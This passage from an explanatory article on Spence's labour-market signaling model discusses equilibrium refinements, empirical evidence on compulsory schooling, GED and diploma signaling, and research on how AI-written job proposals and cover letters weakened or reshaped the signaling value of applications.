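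Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, therefore restricted what employers may believe about a worker who chooses a level of education that nobody chooses in equilibrium. Under their intuitive criterion, employers rule out any type of worker who would lose by choosing that level even if employers responded as favorably as they reasonably could. The equilibrium fails if, once employers have ruled those types out, one of the remaining types would be sure to gain by switching to that level.

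In the pooling equilibrium where q1 is 0.5, everyone earns 1.5 without education. An educated worker could earn at most 2.

- Group I would lose even at that wage if 2 − y < 1.5, which means y > 0.5.
- Group II would gain at that wage if 2 − y/2 > 1.5, which means y < 1.

An applicant with 0.8 units of education must therefore belong to Group II. Employers should pay 2, which leaves the applicant 1.6 after the cost of education, so the pooling equilibrium fails. The equilibrium in which everybody gets 0.4 units fails in the same way, since a Group II worker could stand out by getting 1 unit.

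The criterion also eliminates wasteful separation. If y* is 1.5, a worker with 1.2 units can't belong to Group I, because a Group I worker would keep at most 0.8, less than the 1 they already have. Employers should therefore pay this worker 2 as well. The same argument applies to every y* above 1, so only the Riley outcome is left.

This result depends on enough education being available. Noldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, showed that several pooling equilibria can survive if education is capped below 1 unit. With a cap of 0.8, for example, the pooling equilibrium at 0.4 units would survive because a Group II worker would need more than 0.9 units to stand out. With three or more types of worker, the intuitive criterion is often too weak to select the Riley outcome, so economists use stricter versions.

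Noldeke and van Damme focused on another problem. If only Group II workers enroll, employers can identify them on the first day of school and should offer them 2 immediately instead of waiting for them to finish. But if enrolling is enough to earn 2, Group I will enroll too. Noldeke and van Damme let employers make offers throughout a worker's schooling and applied a stricter criterion than Cho and Kreps's. Separation was then never quite complete, but the result approached the Riley outcome as the time between offers shrank. A worker who refused the first offer received only unacceptable ones for a while, so refusing worked much like committing to stay in school.

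### Stiglitz's objection

The intuitive criterion selects the Riley outcome however rare Group I is, which is hard to accept. If q1 is 0.1, everyone can earn 1.9 without education. At a wage of 2, a Group II worker with 0.15 units of education would keep 1.925, while a Group I worker would keep at most 1.85. Only Group II could gain from this choice, so the criterion rules out the pool and leads to the Riley outcome, in which Group I workers keep 1 and Group II workers keep 1.5. Both groups would be much better off in the pool. With no Group I workers at all, Group II would earn 2 without any education, but the criterion implies that even one Group I worker in a million would make every Group II worker spend 0.5 on education.

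Joseph Stiglitz found a flaw in this reasoning, which Cho and Kreps discussed in their paper. If employers conclude that people with 0.15 units belong to Group II, they should also conclude that people with none belong to Group I, and cut their wage to 1. Group I workers would then want the 0.15 units too, since they would keep 1.85. Once both groups had the education, employers would pay 1.9, and Group II workers would keep only 1.825. That is less than they had at the start, so they would no longer gain from the switch that was supposed to break the pool.

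Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, described the general complaint that the criterion measures every deviation against what workers get in the equilibrium in question, even though they can't count on getting it if that equilibrium is about to collapse. One could answer that a lone worker who tries 0.15 units barely changes what employers think of everyone else, but this defense seems weak in Spence's model, where employers keep revising their beliefs and other Group II workers would soon copy a successful experiment. Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive".

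In 1993 George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proposed getting around the objection by comparing whole equilibria instead of adjusting one belief at a time. Their method often leaves more than one equilibrium when there are many types. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, developed a related test that leaves only one in Spence's model, apart from exceptional cases. It selects the equilibrium that is best for the most productive type, breaking ties by the next most productive type, and so on. In the two-group example, the more productive group gets 1.5 under separation and 2 − q1 in the pool without education, so the workers separate if Group I makes up more than half the workforce and pool otherwise.

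The reasoning is clearer with three types. In Zeng's example, 35 percent of workers produce 1, 20 percent produce 2 and 45 percent produce 3, and a unit of education costs them 1, 1/2 and 1/3. They keep the following amounts:

| | Produces 1 | Produces 2 | Produces 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate at least cost | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| All pool without education | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The top two types pool with education | 1 | 1.85 | 2.13 |

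Zeng's test selects the last row. The best workers prefer it to pooling with everyone, though only just. The middle type would rather stay in the full pool, but once the best workers leave, employers would pay people without education only 1.36, the average for the two remaining types. The middle type then does better by following the best workers and getting the education. (The paper gives their level of education as 1.1, but the payoffs require about 1.69, and at 1.1 the lowest type would copy them.)

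This selects the same outcome as Wilson's approach to insurance, so which side moves first matters less. A 1997 model by Noldeke and Larry Samuelson, which Zeng cites, also provides some support. In their model, the two sides of the market learn from experience. In a two-type version of Spence's game, the outcomes to which the market keeps returning always include the one that is best for the more productive type, but may not include the Riley outcome.

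Other researchers have changed the game itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list models in which employers see signals imperfectly, and others in which they must pay to see them. That cost is a particular problem for the equilibrium in which everyone gets the same useless education. If employers are sure that every applicant has this education, they have no reason to pay to check, and if they don't check, workers have no reason to get it.

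## Evidence from schooling and from job applications written with AI

It is hard to test whether education works as a signal, because other theories predict the same wages. Spence laid out the problem in 1981 by comparing three reasons educated workers might earn more. In the signaling model, they were more productive to begin with. In the human capital model, school made them more productive. In the rationing model, productivity depends on the job, good jobs are scarce, and employers give them to applicants with more schooling.

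All three can produce the outcome of Spence's original example, in which Group I gets no schooling and earns 1 while Group II gets schooling and earns 2. The models disagree only about workers who have the "wrong" amount of schooling for their group, and in equilibrium there are none to observe:

| | Output of a Group I worker with schooling | Output of a Group II worker without schooling |
|---|---|---|
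| Signaling | 1 | 2 |
| Human capital | 2 | 1 |
| Rationing | 1 or 2, depending on the job | 1 or 2, depending on the job |

If schools closed, total output would stay the same under signaling or rationing, but under human capital Group II would produce half as much.

More detailed wage data cannot separate the effect of skill learned at school from the effect of signaling. Suppose that 1 percent more schooling raises productivity by α percent, and that people whose schooling costs are 1 percent lower have, on average, ε percent more ability. In Spence's 1981 model, 1 percent more schooling then goes with a wage that is (α + ε)/(1 + ε) percent higher. If α is 0.5 and ε is 0, the wage is 0.5 percent higher, entirely because of skill learned at school. If α is 0 and ε is 1, it is also 0.5 percent higher, but entirely because of signaling. Researchers therefore look for people whose schooling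 changed for reasons unrelated to their ability.

### Extra years that the law required

The best evidence for human capital comes from people whom the law kept in school. In *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, Angrist and Krueger used the fact that American children born early in the year start school slightly older and can therefore drop out after fewer years. They estimated that compulsory schooling laws keep as many as 25 percent of potential dropouts in school, and that the extra schooling raises their earnings. Birthdays presumably have little to do with ability, so the higher pay can't simply come from abler people choosing to stay longer. According to Pischke and von Wachter, most estimates of the return to compulsory schooling are between 10 and 15 percent.

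Signaling could still account for part of that gain. An employer who sees ten years of schooling on an application usually doesn't know that the law required the tenth, so he pays the applicant like someone who chose to stay in school.

Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used this weakness to test for signaling. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1960 and 1975, with its 732 municipalities making the change at different times. Employers probably knew when the reform had reached the main town in their area, so they could tell that a young man from that town had stayed in school because he had to. They could infer nothing about his ability from the extra schooling, so it raised his pay only if it made him more productive. Employers were much less likely to know the dates for all the small places nearby, which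 had 3,500 people on average. For men from those places, the extra pay would also include any signaling value.

The signaling part should also shrink as employers see how people work. In the model that Aryal and colleagues used, the weight that employers still put on schooling as a clue to ability after t years is

θ = (1 − κ)/(1 + (t − 1)κ),

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which they learn. If κ were 1/4, the weight would fall to a half after three years and a quarter after nine.

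The earnings of Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1980 fit this pattern. For men from the smaller places, the return to an extra year of school started high, fell quickly, and settled at around 5.5 percent after 15 years of work. For men from the main towns, it averaged 8.8 percent and showed no clear trend. Aryal and colleagues combined the two groups and estimated a return over a whole career of 7.9 percent per year of school. About 5.5 percentage points of that (70 percent) came from higher productivity and 2.4 (30 percent) from signaling.

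This is the most direct answer to Spence's problem among these studies, but the split depends on a guess about what employers knew and on the assumption that the effect of schooling on productivity changed over a career in the same way for both groups of men. The reform concerned the eighth and ninth years of school, so the proportions could be quite different for a university degree.

Using a similar research design, however, Pischke and von Wachter found that extra compulsory schooling in Germany did not raise wages. They suspected that German pupils had already learned the basic skills that matter most for work. The result suggests that the extra schooling taught little that employers would pay for and, if employers didn't know the law had required it, that it had no signaling value either.

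Lang and Kropp (1986), in *Human Capital Versus Sorting*, looked instead at people whom compulsory attendance laws did not bind. In Spence's model, if a law makes Group I complete more schooling, Group II must also get more to distinguish itself. If school only builds skill, a student who already planned to stay past the legal minimum has no reason to change his plans. Lang and Kropp found that American attendance laws raised enrollment at ages they did not directly affect, and concluded that this contradicted the human capital hypothesis.

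That conclusion seems too strong. The finding counts against the theory that schooling only builds skill, but a mixture of skill-building and signaling, like the one in Norway, would also lead some students to stay longer. States may also have tightened their laws when families already wanted more education.

### Certificates and pass marks

Researchers can also test for signaling by comparing equally skilled people with and without a certificate. Americans who leave high school early can take the GED, an eight-hour set of exams that leads to a high-school equivalency certificate. States used to set different pass marks, so a score that earned the certificate in one state could fall short in another. In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) used Social Security records to compare the earnings of dropouts who had the same scores but faced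 different pass marks. They found that the certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 percent but had no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts.

Tyler, Murnane and Willett's earlier version, *Estimating the Impact of the GED on the Earnings of Young Dropouts*, explains why they attribute the rise in pay mainly to signaling. People with low GED scores seldom get much further education, so the certificate can't have raised their pay by sending them to college. The estimate applies only to people who wanted the certificate and scored near the pass mark.

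Later work has been less favorable to the GED. Texas raised its pass mark in 1997, and *Modeling the signaling value of the GED* (Lofstrom and Tyler, 2008) compared people who had passed before the change with people who got the same scores afterwards and failed. It found no evidence that the certificate raised earnings. One possible reason is that Texas had long kept its pass mark low. That would fit Spence's model, in which a standard that Group I can meet easily doesn't separate the groups. *The GED* (Heckman, Humphries and Mader, 2010), a review, also concluded that the certificate had minimal value in the labor market.

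Damon Clark and Paco Martorell found a similar result for the ordinary high-school diploma in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014). In states that require students to pass an exit exam before they graduate, they compared the later earnings of students who barely passed with those of students who barely failed. The diploma made little difference to earnings. But this comparison tests only the value of the diploma itself, because a student who narrowly fails has still spent about as long in high school as one who narrowly passes. Employers may be paying for those years, whether as a signal or as training.

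### What happens when writing becomes cheap

Language models have made written job applications almost effortless, a sudden change with no equivalent for degrees. A letter tailored to a particular job used to take time and some skill, but a model can now write one in seconds.

A signal can still work after its costs fall. If AI halved both groups' costs in Spence's example, the standards that separate them would lie between 2 and 4 instead of between 1 and 2, and good applicants could still stand out by tailoring their letters more. But there is a limit to how closely a letter can fit a job. If that limit were 1.5, the groups could no longer separate. They also couldn't separate if AI wrote equally good letters for everyone at the same tiny cost.

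Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where freelancers apply for short jobs with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they responded to the particular job, and Galdin and Silbert marked down those that a worker had copied from an earlier application. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

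Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on a proposal. Even so, the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when he spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals therefore gave employers useful information about effort they couldn't see. The table compares that period with the months after late March 2024.

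| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of five-star completion per extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | none |

Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.88 on average, and workers who spent more time on them got lower scores. The scores of all proposals also became more spread out, so employers' loss of interest was not caused by every application looking the same. Time spent on a proposal still predicted a good result after 2022, but employers could no longer judge from the text how much time a worker had spent.

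Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model on data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate hiring without the information in proposals, leaving employers with only prices and visible characteristics such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs of doing a job, so competition on price favored the less able. Reputation and other visible characteristics helped employers little because they accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

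Wages fell by 5 percent in the simulation. Employers hired less able workers but paid them less, so they were almost as well off as before. Workers as a group lost 4 percent of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. In Spence's basic example, ending signaling would save the resources spent on it without reducing output. In the simulation, total gains fell by 1 percent because employers made worse hiring choices.

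These figures come from a simulation and do not describe what happened on Freelancer.com, where tailoring kept some of its value in 2024. They also depend on the assumption that more able workers find it easier to put more effort into a proposal. Galdin and Silbert used this assumption, a version of the single-crossing condition, to infer ability from workers' choices, so their simulation can't test it.

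### Who gained from the AI tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, give more direct evidence on whose signaling costs fell. They studied the same platform around April 19, 2023, when it introduced its AI tool for members on certain paid plans, and measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between a proposal and the job description. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written more generic proposals gained the most. For a worker whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation more tailored than average, the gain from access was 54 percent smaller. The tool therefore narrowed the differences between workers that had made tailoring informative.

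Employers adjusted within a month. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52 percent. It weakened by 70 percent for proposals written with the tool and by 36 percent for those written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so people who still wrote their own proposals lost part of the reward for doing so. Employers who had hired before the change reacted more strongly than those who had not.

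Reputation on the platform, by contrast, became 22 percent more important for callbacks. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that workers completed, or wages. They suggest that work histories made up for some of the lost information. That may be too optimistic, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation revealed little about ability. Removing signaling entirely in Galdin and Silbert's simulation reduced the hiring rate by only 1.5 percent, so a stable rate doesn't show that employers were still choosing equally good workers. Greater reliance on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

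Some differences between applicants remained when they used AI. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute, but the same worker was more likely to get an offer when he spent longer editing. Cui and colleagues did not treat this as proof that editing helps, because workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them. If editing does help, it could itself become a costly signal.

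Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, ran two field experiments with cover letters. Language models again improved weaker applicants' letters most, but this didn't bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized parts that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. AI had made the routine parts easy for everyone to write, but good human-written letters were still scarce and could stand out if recruiters recognized them.

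### When AI makes differences clearer

Weaker writers gained most in both of these studies, but that need not always happen. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of a pitch as

s = a + e + Gb + noise,

where a is effort, e is expertise, b is the improvement that a particular person gets from AI, and G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if not. What matters is how b varies with e. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 6 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 to the expert's and 3 to the novice's, both score 7 and the reader can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows from 2 points to 4. An equal boost for everyone would leave the gap as it was, and a reader who knew about it could simply subtract it. But if the boost varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to expertise, it adds noise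 and makes judging harder.

In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged whether the writers were experts, knowing which pitches had involved ChatGPT. They rated those pitches slightly higher, but on average they put the chance that the writer was an expert at 45 percent with or without ChatGPT. They were worse at telling which writers were experts when ChatGPT was involved. Their errors rose by 4 to 9 percent, although one measure, the plain squared error, showed no clear change. They were also willing to pay 6 to 9 percent more for other evidence, such as a background check.

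The results behind the average differed by country. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and one measure of the judges' errors rose by roughly 19 percent. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and the same measure fell by roughly 16 percent. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright had expected this, because someone with limited English may still know the vocabulary of their own field and be able to guide ChatGPT there. A second measure of errors differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. If newer models can write a convincing pitch without expert guidance, experts would presumably lose some of their advantage.
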